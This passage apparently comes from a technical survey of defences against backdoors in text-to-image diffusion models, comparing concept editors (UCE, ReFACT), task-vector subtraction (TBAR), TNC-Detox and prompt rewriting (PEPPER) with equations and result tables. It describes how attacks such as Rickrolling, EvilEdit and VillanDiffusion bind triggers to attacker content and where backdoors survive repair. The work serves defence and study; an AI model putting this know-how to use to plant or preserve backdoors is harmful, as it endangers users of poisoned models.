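Struppek and colleagues measure distance with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Because the U-Net receives the full vectors, a repair may need to use mean squared error instead, which would match them more closely.

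### Treating the trigger as a concept

In T2IShield, once Wang and colleagues have located a trigger, they treat it as a concept and edit the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. The method does not train on captions.

They tried two existing concept editors that were built for other purposes and don't need any pictures. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) removes artists' styles and unsafe content by changing the U-Net's cross-attention layers. ReFACT updates outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, by changing one layer of the text encoder.

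An edit of this kind specifies only what the trigger should become, so the features for the rest of the prompt have to recover without a target of their own. The reversed Rickrolling objective sets a more complete target because it specifies the correct features for the whole prompt, including the words after the trigger.

### How UCE changes the keys and values

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The same formula applies to both, so let $W^{old}$ be either of them before the edit and $W$ the same matrix afterwards. The defender lists the concepts to edit, $E$, and the concepts to preserve, $P$. The new matrix minimises

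$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \| W c_i - v_i^* \|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W c_j - W^{old} c_j \|_2^2$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are text features. For a trigger, the target is $v_i^* = W^{old} c_0$, the output that the old matrix gives for the features $c_0$ of an empty prompt.

To write the solution compactly, let the columns of a matrix $C_E$ be the features of the concepts to edit, the columns of $V_E$ their targets, and the columns of $C_P$ the features of the concepts to preserve. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has a single minimum (as long as the inverse below exists), and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

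$$W = \big( V_E C_E^T + W^{old} C_P C_P^T \big) \big( C_E C_E^T + C_P C_P^T \big)^{-1}$$

A small example shows why the list of preserved concepts matters. Suppose text features have only two numbers and $W^{old} = (2, 1)$, so each output is a single number. The trigger's output should fall from 2 to 1 to match the empty prompt's output, and all other outputs should stay the same.

| Features | Old output | Desired output | New output, preserving "boat" only | New output, preserving "boat" and the empty prompt |
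|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| "Boat" (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Empty prompt (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

When the defender preserves only "boat", the edit meets both of its requirements exactly but doubles the output for the empty prompt. This would be a serious side effect, because guidance uses the empty prompt at every denoising step. When the defender also preserves the empty prompt, the formula has three requirements but only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot meet any of them exactly.

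Real text features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so there is much more room. The extra room creates another difficulty, because the matrix in the formula has no inverse unless the lists contain at least 768 independent sets of features. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version of UCE with a third term in the objective that guarantees an inverse. TIME, an earlier editor that UCE generalises, uses $\lambda \| W - W^{old} \|_F^2$, which penalises any change to the matrix. With this penalty, one trigger $c$ and no preserved concepts, the solution simplifies to

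$$W = W^{old} + \frac{(v^* - W^{old} c)\, c^T}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}$$

The output for another word with features $x$ then changes in proportion to $c^T x$, which measures how much the word's features overlap with the trigger's. Words with no overlap keep their old output, but the output for a word with a large overlap changes noticeably unless the defender preserves it.

Gandikota and colleagues showed that UCE can make many edits at once. Stable Diffusion's FID was 14.49 before editing, 15.09 after they erased 100 artists and 72.40 after 500. A defender erasing a handful of triggers is far below the number of edits at which image quality collapses. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a comparison method because it needs no retraining and works on different model designs.

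### How ReFACT changes the encoder

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer of the text encoder that processes one token at a time. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. ReFACT treats $W$ as a lookup table. The input vector to $W$ is a key, which represents something like "the President of the United States", and the output vector is the value stored under that key.

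To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, ReFACT replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda \big( C^{-1} k_* \big)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{\big( C^{-1} k_* \big)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, since the denominator cancels. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$. The matrix $C$, which Arad and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, captures which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text. Its inverse gives those directions little weight, so the output hardly changes for a key that resembles the trigger's only along them. The penalty in TIME weights all directions equally, so it lacks this protection.

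The key is the average internal representation of the phrase's last token over several prompts that contain the phrase. Finding the value takes a short optimisation:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp\big( d(E_v(s), E(x_1)) \big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big( d(E_v(s), E(x_j)) \big)}$$

Here $s$ is the phrase to edit, $E_v(s)$ is its encoding with $v$ inserted at the chosen layer, and $d$ is ordinary distance. The text $x_1$ expresses the desired new meaning. The other texts are contrasts, which include the old meaning and some unrelated captions. The fraction is small when the phrase's encoding is close to the new meaning and far from the contrasts.

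In T2IShield, Wang and colleagues edit layer 7, using the trigger as both the phrase to edit and the old meaning, and an empty prompt as the new meaning. The optimisation makes ReFACT slower than UCE. It takes 63 seconds per trigger, compared with 5 for UCE, but the defender needs to run it only once per trigger.

ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters. In tests on 100 edits of roles and appearances, the edited phrase produced the desired picture 93.4% of the time, and 95.4% of pictures for similar but unrelated prompts stayed correct. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 12.47 after editing and 12.67 before. Arad and colleagues also made 90 edits to one model, one after another, and these worked almost as well as single edits.

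The edits also spread to related wording. For example, changing "a cat" also changed "kitten". This spread is useful for updating a fact but risky for removing a trigger that is an ordinary word, because a defender who blanks "kitty" could weaken the model's response to "cat".

### T2IShield's results by attack and editor

Wang and colleagues tested the two editors on eight Rickrolling triggers and eight VillanDiffusion triggers, with 100 triggered prompts for each. Besides ASR, they measured Average Similarity to Benign (ASB), which uses CLIP to compare the repaired model's pictures with pictures for the same prompts without the trigger. A higher ASB is better. The results below are averages of their figures for each attack.

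| Attack | Measure | No repair | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | ASR | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | ASB | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | ASR | 98% | 41% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | ASB | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Over all 16 triggers, ReFACT reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1%. This result is the basis for Wang and colleagues' claim that T2IShield neutralises 99% of poisoned samples once it has located the trigger. The 99% excludes failures of detection and localisation, but these matter less than they might seem to, because the defender needs to locate a trigger in only one prompt to remove it from all later ones. Mistaking a harmless word for the trigger does more harm, because it blanks that word for every user.

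UCE's ASR of zero on Rickrolling is misleading, because its pictures are hardly any closer to what the user wanted than those from the unrepaired model, which show the attacker's content. UCE's ASB is 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the unrepaired model. Wang and colleagues explain that triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are harder to represent in cross-attention than in the text encoder.

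The explanation is simpler for Rickrolling, where the backdoored encoder has already replaced the boat on the lake with Rick Astley by the time the features reach cross-attention. UCE can stop the U-Net from drawing Astley, but it can't restore the boat, which the features no longer represent. Like retraining the U-Net, the edit would probably also make the model worse at drawing Astley on request. ReFACT acts inside the encoder, before the original request is lost.

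On VillanDiffusion, the triggers "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko" still worked on every prompt after UCE, while "latte" worked on 5% and "anonymous" on none. Two of the three that survived are ordinary words, which doesn't fit the explanation about meaningless tokens. UCE may have changed the main cross-attention weights while the backdoor stayed in the LoRA adapter, whose contribution the model adds separately. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they merged the adapter before editing.

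ReFACT succeeds against VillanDiffusion even though that attack leaves the text encoder unchanged. The edit prevents the trigger's features from reaching the U-Net. The backdoor stays in the adapter, so anyone who later combines the U-Net and adapter with an ordinary CLIP encoder will reactivate it.

With this repair, the user also loses the normal use of the trigger word, since a model that treats "coffee" as an empty prompt can't be expected to draw coffee. ASB doesn't measure this loss because the benign pictures come from prompts without the trigger word. Wang and colleagues also don't report quality scores for clean prompts after the edits, so the best evidence that ReFACT preserves other abilities comes from the original tests on facts. They report results for only two attacks, but later papers have tested both editors on more.

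### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

ReFACT changes one matrix to store a new meaning for the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) look for the backdoor in all the trainable weights and subtract it.

Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), builds on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after learning a task minus its weights before. Adding a task vector to a model can give it an ability, and subtracting the vector can remove one. This works cleanly only if the weight changes for one task barely affect other tasks. Abdelraheem and colleagues propose that the weight changes for a backdoor likewise barely affect the model's normal abilities.

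The defender never sees the weights from before the attack, so TBAR estimates the backdoor's task vector by strengthening the backdoor. It fine-tunes the backdoored model, with weights $\theta_b$, on a small set of triggered examples labelled with the attacker's target. If the new weights are $\theta_{b+t}$, the estimated trigger vector and the repaired weights are

$$\hat{\tau}_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\, \hat{\tau}_t$$

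Suppose a model has three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.80), and the extra training changes them to (0.50, −0.16, 0.90). The trigger vector is (0, 0.04, 0.10). With $\alpha = 2$, the repaired weights are (0.50, −0.28, 0.60). The first weight stays the same because the extra training did not change it.

Abdelraheem and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on a validation set. In one set of tests, a value 10% too high or too low made little difference. Adding clean examples to the triggered ones made the results worse, which makes sense because the vector then also includes some of the model's normal abilities.

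They tested the method on CLIP as an image classifier, including the large version (ViT-L/14) whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. The backdoor triggers were a patch (BadNet), overlaid noise (Blended), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) and an optimised patch (BadCLIP). TBAR used 1,500 triggered examples, while CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence, used 100,000 clean ones. Each cell shows attack success first and accuracy on clean images second.

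| Attack | Before repair | CleanCLIP | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% / 74.9% | 1.4% / 69.0% | 0.1% / 74.2% |
| Blended | 99.9% / 74.8% | 0.3% / 69.3% | 0.2% / 74.3% |
| WaNet | 99.8% / 74.8% | 0.1% / 70.6% | 0.2% / 74.1% |
| BadCLIP | 100.0% / 74.8% | 73.6% / 70.6% | 0.1% / 72.7% |

The largest difference is on BadCLIP, which mostly survives fine-tuning on clean data. TBAR also reduces accuracy less on every attack. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to get the triggered examples wrong, did about as well as TBAR in these tests. But the defender has to stop at the right moment, because further training often sharply reduces clean accuracy.

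TBAR normally needs the trigger, but Abdelraheem and colleagues also paired it with DECREE, which reconstructs an image trigger from the model. On ViT-L/14, this version left attack success at 15.3% for BadNet and at about 1% or less for Blended and WaNet. They could not apply it to BadCLIP because DECREE fails to detect that attack.

Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test TBAR on image generators or on text triggers. Their first experiments froze the text encoder, and later ones trained all of CLIP but still used image triggers. The low scores therefore show that a backdoor can occupy a separable direction in CLIP's weights, but they do not show that a Rickrolling backdoor does.

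Applying TBAR to Rickrolling would also require the defender to know the attacker's target, or at least to describe it from the pictures that the trigger produces, in order to strengthen the backdoor. The reversed objective requires only the clean version of the prompt.

### Distortion around the attacker's target

All these methods aim to break the link between the trigger and the target. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) argues that breaking the link does not undo everything an attack does to the encoder. Chen and Zhu trained Rickrolling backdoors that add an attribute, such as a black-and-white style, and then studied prompts without the trigger. In one example, the attack had weakened the same style it was designed to add, and the backdoored model drew a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat".

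They measure how far the attack has moved a prompt's features with a semantic drift score:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big( f_{clean}(x),\, f_{bd}(x) \big)$$

Here $f_{clean}$ and $f_{bd}$ are the clean and backdoored encoders. A score of 0 means the features still point in the same direction. For each style, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo", to make 120 prompts. The 120 control prompts used neutral words such as "photo".

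| Attacker's target | Average drift near the target, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blur | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

The drift of the control prompts is close to zero, so even a ratio of 9.43 need not mean a large drift. The drift affects users only if it changes the pictures. Chen and Zhu therefore generated matching pairs of pictures from the clean and backdoored models with the same starting noise, and used a separate clean CLIP model to score how well each picture fitted its prompt.

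For the black-and-white attack, the scores fell significantly more for prompts about that style than for the controls ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$), by as much as 0.10 from a normal score of about 0.30. For dogs there was no significant difference ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$), so the measured drift in the encoder did not make the pictures worse in general.

Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their argument that the dog attack still causes severe failures for some prompts. At the worst 5% of prompts, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls. At the worst 1%, both drops round to 0.042, and the drop for controls was slightly larger.

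Their explanation for the drift starts with the two losses in Rickrolling. The backdoor loss draws triggered prompts towards the target's features, while the utility loss holds clean prompts in place. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself therefore moves little and the surrounding region has to absorb the strain. If $\Delta f(x) = f_{bd}(x) - f_{clean}(x)$ is the change in a prompt's features, then for a prompt at a small distance $\delta$ from the target $x_0$,

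$$\Delta f(x_0 + \delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J_\Delta(x_0)\, \delta$$

where $J_\Delta$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how quickly the change varies from one prompt to the next. In the black-and-white case, the variation was larger near the target than elsewhere and ran mostly along a few directions. A style applies to many subjects, which may be why an attack on it spreads further than an attack on dogs.

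This also explains why Struppek and colleagues found almost no damage to clean prompts. They averaged over thousands of ordinary captions, and very few of those mention black-and-white photographs.

When Chen and Zhu used Textual Inversion, which only adds a new token, the scores for black-and-white prompts largely overlapped with those for the controls. The objection therefore applies mainly to attacks that retrain the encoder.

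Chen and Zhu conclude that T2IShield's edits leave the drift in place. They reason that making the trigger behave like an empty prompt should barely change the features of prompts without the trigger. They measured backdoored encoders but no repaired ones, so they have not tested this conclusion.

UCE doesn't change the encoder, so the encoder's drift score must stay exactly the same. ReFACT very plausibly can't repair the surrounding damage either, because its formula keeps changes to other text small. TBAR is harder to predict. Strengthening the backdoor might distort the same region further, in which case subtracting the trigger vector would reverse some of the drift.

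### Realigning or restoring the encoder

Chen and Zhu propose, but have not tested, a remedy that aligns the damaged encoder with a clean one on a varied set of prompts while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together.

The reversed Rickrolling objective can do most of this if the teacher is a clean encoder. The cleaning loss then disconnects the trigger, and the utility loss moves ordinary prompts back to their original features. If the teacher is instead a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder, the utility loss preserves the drift from those features. Random captions seldom mention the attacker's target, so the defender should add many that do, such as "a grayscale photo of a bridge" after a black-and-white attack.

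A defender who has a clean encoder may not need to train anything. Rickrolling changes only the encoder, and Struppek and colleagues assume that the rest of the generator was trained with the clean version. Restoring the original public encoder therefore removes both the backdoor and the drift, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Comparing the model's encoder with the official file also shows whether anyone has changed it, although a difference could come from harmless fine-tuning.

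Restoring the public encoder is less suitable if the model's owner has trained the encoder on new subjects, because the model would lose them. Realignment could keep them if the defender leaves prompts about those subjects out of the cleaning set.

The U-Net may also have adapted to the altered encoder. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an attack that first shapes how the encoder represents its triggers and then trains the image generator with them. The public encoder may no longer match such a U-Net, and the U-Net may have learned part of the backdoor. A defender can check by restoring the public encoder and generating pictures from clean and triggered prompts. If the clean pictures are worse than before or the attacker's content still appears, the U-Net needs repair as well.

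## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown or is an ordinary phrase

Most removal methods so far require knowing the trigger. A defender who has only a suspicious prompt could first locate the trigger, for example with the substitution method of Li and colleagues, and then run SKD-CAG or a concept editor. Any error in locating the trigger would carry over into the repair.

Knowing the trigger may not be enough either. If an EvilEdit backdoor makes the model draw a zebra for "beautiful dog", a repair that makes the model treat the phrase as blank text removes the zebra, but users who ask for a beautiful dog still don't get one.

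*Backdoor Sentinel*, a February 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, proposes a solution to both problems. Its repair method, TNC-Detox, trains the model on the whole flagged prompt, using another model's pictures as examples of what to draw. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and rewrite prompts before the model receives them.

### How TNC-Detox repairs the model

TNC-Detox starts from two outputs of TNC-Detect, a flagged prompt and the denoising steps at which the predicted noise jumped. The defender also needs a reference model, another image generator that produces normal images for the flagged prompt.

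1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt by adding objects, settings or events before or after it. Its instructions forbid any change to the original words, so every version contains the trigger, whatever it is.
2. For each version, the reference model draws a clean picture and the backdoored model draws a poisoned one.
3. The defender sets a repair window, which runs from the start of generation to the last step at which the detector found a jump.
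4. For each training example, the defender picks a pair of pictures, a random step $t$ in the window and random noise $\epsilon$, and adds the same noise to both pictures.
5. The defender adjusts the backdoored model's weights to reduce two losses.

The amount of noise depends on the step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the picture in compressed form, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. At high $t$, little of the picture is left.

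The noise-regression loss uses only the clean picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ref} = \big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_{ref,t},\, t,\, c_p) - \epsilon \big\|_2^2$$

where $c_p$ is the triggered prompt. This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, applied to a picture of a dog with the caption "beautiful dog". It needs no version of the prompt without the trigger, which SKD-CAG does.

The decoupling loss is the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the two noisy pictures:

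$$\mathcal{L}_{decouple} = \cos\big( \epsilon_\theta(x_{ref,t},\, t,\, c_p),\; \epsilon_\theta(x_{poison,t},\, t,\, c_p) \big)$$

The total is $\mathcal{L}_{ref} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{decouple}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose the noise is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the model predicts it correctly for both pictures. The regression loss is zero and the cosine is 1, so the total is 0.1. If the prediction for the poisoned picture changes to $(0.8, -0.6)$, the cosine and the total both fall to zero. The total is therefore lower when the model denoises the poisoned picture wrongly. If a zebra starts to emerge under a triggered prompt, the model should no longer be able to finish it.

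Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss doesn't restore the right content and may reduce image quality. The earliest steps are particularly risky because noise almost hides both pictures, so the decoupling loss pushes the model to treat nearly identical inputs differently. The low value of $\lambda$ presumably limits the harm.

Training takes 50 updates with two pairs each, so it uses each of the 100 pairs about once. The repair takes about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

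### What the method assumes

The reference model can be a black box, because the defender needs only its pictures. It can have backdoors of its own as long as it draws the flagged prompt normally, which the defender can check by looking at a few samples. A reference model is harder to use if the prompt mentions something that only the defender's own model can draw, such as a company's mascot. The reference model would draw something else, and training on those pictures could make the repaired model lose the ability to draw the mascot.

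TNC-Detox also needs one correctly flagged prompt, but TNC-Detect can flag a clean prompt by mistake. The "poisoned" pictures would then be ordinary ones, and the decoupling loss would train the model to denoise them badly. Wang and colleagues did not test this case. A defender can guard against false alarms by comparing the two models' pictures before training, since the method generates them anyway.

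The test results suggest that the model learns to repair more than the one scene described in its training prompts. All 100 of those prompts contain the same original sentence, while the test used hundreds of triggered prompts about many different scenes.

### Results against UCE and ReFACT

Wang and colleagues compared TNC-Detox with the two concept editors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The BadT2I backdoors add a patch to the image, EvilEdit makes the phrase "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, and the DreamBooth backdoor turns a dog into a dog toy. They also tested TNC-Detox without the decoupling loss, and with training spread over all denoising steps. The first table gives the attack success rate.

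| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 48.5% |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 23.2% |
| TNC-Detox, no decoupling | 43.9% | 54.4% | 18.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| TNC-Detox, all steps | 43.0% | 41.8% | 10.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| TNC-Detox | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1.5% |

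Each cell in the next table gives two FID scores, the first for triggered prompts and the second for clean ones. Both scores compare the model's images with those of a clean reference model.

| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.41 / 39.27 | 56.29 / 41.19 | 134.46 / 36.28 | 179.13 / 54.80 | 106.07 / 42.89 |
| ReFACT | 53.12 / 39.39 | 49.51 / 41.18 | 148.31 / 36.76 | 141.09 / 54.75 | 98.01 / 43.02 |
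| UCE | 75.22 / 128.50 | 48.58 / 46.67 | 116.13 / 112.40 | 159.21 / 73.27 | 99.79 / 90.21 |
| TNC-Detox, no decoupling | 52.19 / 44.16 | 54.99 / 43.84 | 94.04 / 40.70 | 61.33 / 39.35 | 65.64 / 42.01 |
| TNC-Detox, all steps | 51.73 / 43.15 | 56.67 / 44.73 | 76.52 / 48.14 | 45.69 / 37.88 | 57.65 / 43.48 |
| TNC-Detox | 46.26 / 43.52 | 49.63 / 46.62 | 60.09 / 44.36 | 36.01 / 35.11 | 47.99 / 42.40 |

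The averages combine very different results across attacks. UCE's average attack success of 23.2% comes almost entirely from the DreamBooth backdoor. On the other three attacks, it suppresses the attacker's content about as well as TNC-Detox. Its main drawback is that it damages ordinary pictures, with clean FID more than tripling on the one-token BadT2I backdoor and on EvilEdit. On the sentence trigger, UCE and TNC-Detox perform almost equally on all three measures.

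ReFACT hardly changes clean pictures, but it works only against the one-token trigger. Wang and colleagues explain that it fails to erase triggers of several tokens.

TNC-Detox raises FID on clean prompts for three of the four attacks. The average across those three goes from 38.9 to 44.8, which is a moderate loss of quality and far smaller than UCE's. The average across all four falls slightly, from 42.89 to 42.40, because FID falls on the fourth attack, DreamBooth.

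The improvement on DreamBooth is also hard to interpret. The training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was probably also the reference for FID, so TNC-Detox had an advantage over the concept editors. If the repair erased some of a company's own fine-tuning, FID would improve because the model's pictures would be closer to those of the original Stable Diffusion.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model repaired after the BadT2I attack could still imitate Van Gogh, Picasso and Japanese ukiyo-e prints, and found a decline of only two or three percentage points. But ordinary Stable Diffusion can also imitate these styles, so the test doesn't show whether the repair preserves private additions to the model.

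Wang and colleagues mention SKD-CAG and SAU as earlier work but do not include them in the comparison. They also did not test any backdoors in the text encoder. If TNC-Detox trains only the U-Net, it should have the same trouble with Rickrolling as SKD-CAG does.

### Why removing the zebra does not bring back the dog

UCE reduces the share of zebras from 46.8% to 0.6%, but its pictures for "beautiful dog" are still far from a clean model's. The triggered FID is 116.13, compared with 60.09 after TNC-Detox. Wang and colleagues write that UCE raises the triggered FID, but their table shows a fall from 134.46, so UCE brings the pictures slightly closer to normal.

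Their explanation of the problem is still sound. EvilEdit overwrote the keys and values for "beautiful dog", and UCE then replaces them with those of an empty prompt, which does nothing to restore the dog. Attack success doesn't reveal this failure because the classifier only checks for the attacker's target, so a picture of an empty field counts as a successful removal.

UCE could also use a better target. Since "dog" still works normally on its own, a defender could make "beautiful dog" produce the same keys and values as "dog", which would lose only the word "beautiful". Wang and colleagues did not try this, and it requires the defender to know both the trigger and the right replacement.

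TNC-Detox requires neither, because the reference model's pictures show a dog. It leaves 4% of the zebras, a higher share than UCE does, but most users should get the dog they asked for.

### Why the choice of steps matters

The repair window covered the first 20% of denoising for the BadT2I backdoors. For EvilEdit and DreamBooth it covered the first 60%, the whole range that TNC-Detect checks.

Wang and colleagues trained the all-steps version longer on the BadT2I sentence trigger to test whether a narrow window of steps helps. The third column is based on the assumption that steps are picked evenly during training.

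| Version | Updates | Expected updates in the first 20% | Attack success | Triggered FID | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 50 | 10 | 41.8% | 56.67 | 44.73 |
| All steps | 100 | 20 | 5.2% | 53.11 | 46.96 |
| All steps | 200 | 40 | 0.3% | 52.08 | 50.62 |
| Repair window only | 50 | 50 | 0% | 49.63 | 46.62 |

The third column probably explains most of the difference. The all-steps version removes nearly all of the backdoor after about 40 updates in the affected part. The other 160 updates remove little of it and probably cause much of the rise in clean FID.

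In another test, widening the window and changing nothing else raised attack success and both FID scores. Cutting the number of training prompts from 100 to 10 mattered less. Attack success was still zero, although the pictures were somewhat worse.

### Results on a larger model

Wang and colleagues repeated the repair on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and kept Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference model. Each cell gives the value before and after the repair.

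| Attack | Attack success | Triggered FID | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% → 0% | 127.80 → 66.14 | 58.50 → 64.85 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% → 0% | 130.39 → 68.86 | 63.64 → 65.18 |
| EvilEdit | 65.1% → 5.5% | 108.48 → 69.34 | 58.84 → 62.28 |
| DreamBooth | 98.6% → 2.5% | 178.65 → 65.46 | 60.98 → 61.04 |

The reference model therefore doesn't need the same architecture as the model under repair. Clean FID rises for every attack, but it is again measured against Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose pictures differ from SDXL's even without a backdoor. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the repaired SDXL's pictures are worse or just different. Wang and colleagues did not test UCE or ReFACT on this model.

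### Rewriting the prompt instead

A defender who can't change the weights can still change the prompt. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, using a filter that makes small random changes. It replaces look-alike characters with the Latin letters they resemble, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and adds or removes letters. "White cat" might become "white gato", and "beautiful car" might become "beautful car".

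These changes reduced attack success from 100% to zero on Rickrolling and on a Textual Inversion backdoor. On two VillanDiffusion triggers, attack success fell only to 28% and 30%. Chew and colleagues chose different settings for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't do. They left the search for a single set of settings for all attacks to later work.

They explained their success by examining the text encoder. Encoder attacks had moved the trigger's features away from those of similar words and towards the attacker's target, so a synonym or misspelling of the trigger should keep its original meaning.

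*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that this doesn't hold for every attack. A model backdoored with EvilEdit to draw a zebra for "beautiful cat" also drew one for "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat). The two findings are compatible because EvilEdit changes the cross-attention matrices, which also affects other phrases with overlapping features.

PEPPER therefore replaces words in the prompt with others that differ in meaning but produce a similar picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". GPT-4.1 rewrites every prompt in this way and adds a few minor details. The defender doesn't need the diffusion model's weights, and doesn't have to know the trigger or detect anything.

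The extra details are meant to reduce the trigger's share of attention. Chew and colleagues argue that if $M$ tokens have equal influence, each gets a share of $1/M$. But Stable Diffusion pads prompts to a fixed length, so a longer prompt replaces padding with words rather than adding tokens. Those words may still draw more attention away from the trigger than padding does.

The table gives PEPPER's attack success rates, as judged by CLIP. Short prompts are "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts are MS-COCO captions with the trigger added.

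| Attack and trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya character | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, Armenian character | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
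| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |

PEPPER almost completely stops the Rickrolling and Textual Inversion backdoors. It fails on the trigger "latte coffee", where even descriptions of a milky drink usually produce the attacker's picture. EvilEdit's low scores on long prompts are weak evidence that PEPPER works, because that attack hardly worked on them without a defence. Short prompts are a better test, and on those "beautiful cat" still produces a zebra about a third of the time.

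On short prompts with the trigger "mb pen", the older random alterations left attack success at 63% and had an FID of 85.11, compared with 1% and 37.95 for PEPPER. Random letter changes can turn "pen" into "pan", which spoils the picture. Replacing words with synonyms left attack success at 100%, even when the method tried to replace every word. One explanation is that "mb" has no synonym and stayed in the prompt. This is simpler than Chew and colleagues' interpretation, which is that nearby words are also affected.

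PEPPER's main drawback is that it changes pictures for everyone, including users who never type a trigger. With the Rickrolling models, FID on clean prompts rose from 23.38 to 31.76 for long prompts and from 12.71 to 27.03 for short ones. Chew and colleagues attribute the rise to small changes of style, but some rewrites also change what the picture shows. GPT-4.1 turned "beautiful car" into a "metallic chariot", and it mistook the meaningless trigger "sks" for a rifle of that name and described a collection of guns. Each prompt also needs a call to a language model, although the small open model Qwen3-8B gave similar protection on most triggers.

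A service can combine PEPPER with UFID, which detects VillanDiffusion well. For the trigger "latte coffee", the combination reduced attack success to 9% on long prompts and zero on short ones. Chew and colleagues report that it reduced attack success to zero on all short prompts, but this holds only when GPT-4o is used to evaluate the images. When CLIP is used instead, the trigger "beautiful cat" still worked 30% of the time.

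Rewriting the prompt is less likely to work against a trigger that isn't tied to particular words. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a trigger can be a meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning may still activate it. PEPPER also leaves the backdoor in the weights, and Chen and Zhu list it among the defences that focus on the trigger and ignore the damage an attack does to other prompts.

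## How unlearning compares with fine-tuning and pruning

Developers used fine-tuning and pruning long before anyone worried about backdoors. They usually fine-tune a model to adapt it to a new task. Pruning removes parts of the network, usually to reduce the computation needed to run it. Both are simpler than the methods described so far, so a defender would have good reason to prefer them if they removed backdoors equally well.

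### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Unlearning a trigger by training is a form of fine-tuning, but the procedures researchers call fine-tuning differ from unlearning in the caption the model receives and the noise it learns to predict.

| Procedure | Caption during training | Noise the model learns to predict | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune reversal | With the trigger | The noise added to a clean picture | The trigger, and clean pictures with captions |
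| Clean fine-tuning | Without the trigger | The noise added to a clean picture | Clean pictures with captions |
| SKD-CAG | With the trigger | The model's own prediction for the clean caption | The trigger, captions, and latents to add noise to |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues use finetune reversal as a comparison for SKD-CAG. It minimises the ordinary training loss

$$\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{tr}) - \epsilon \|_2^2$$

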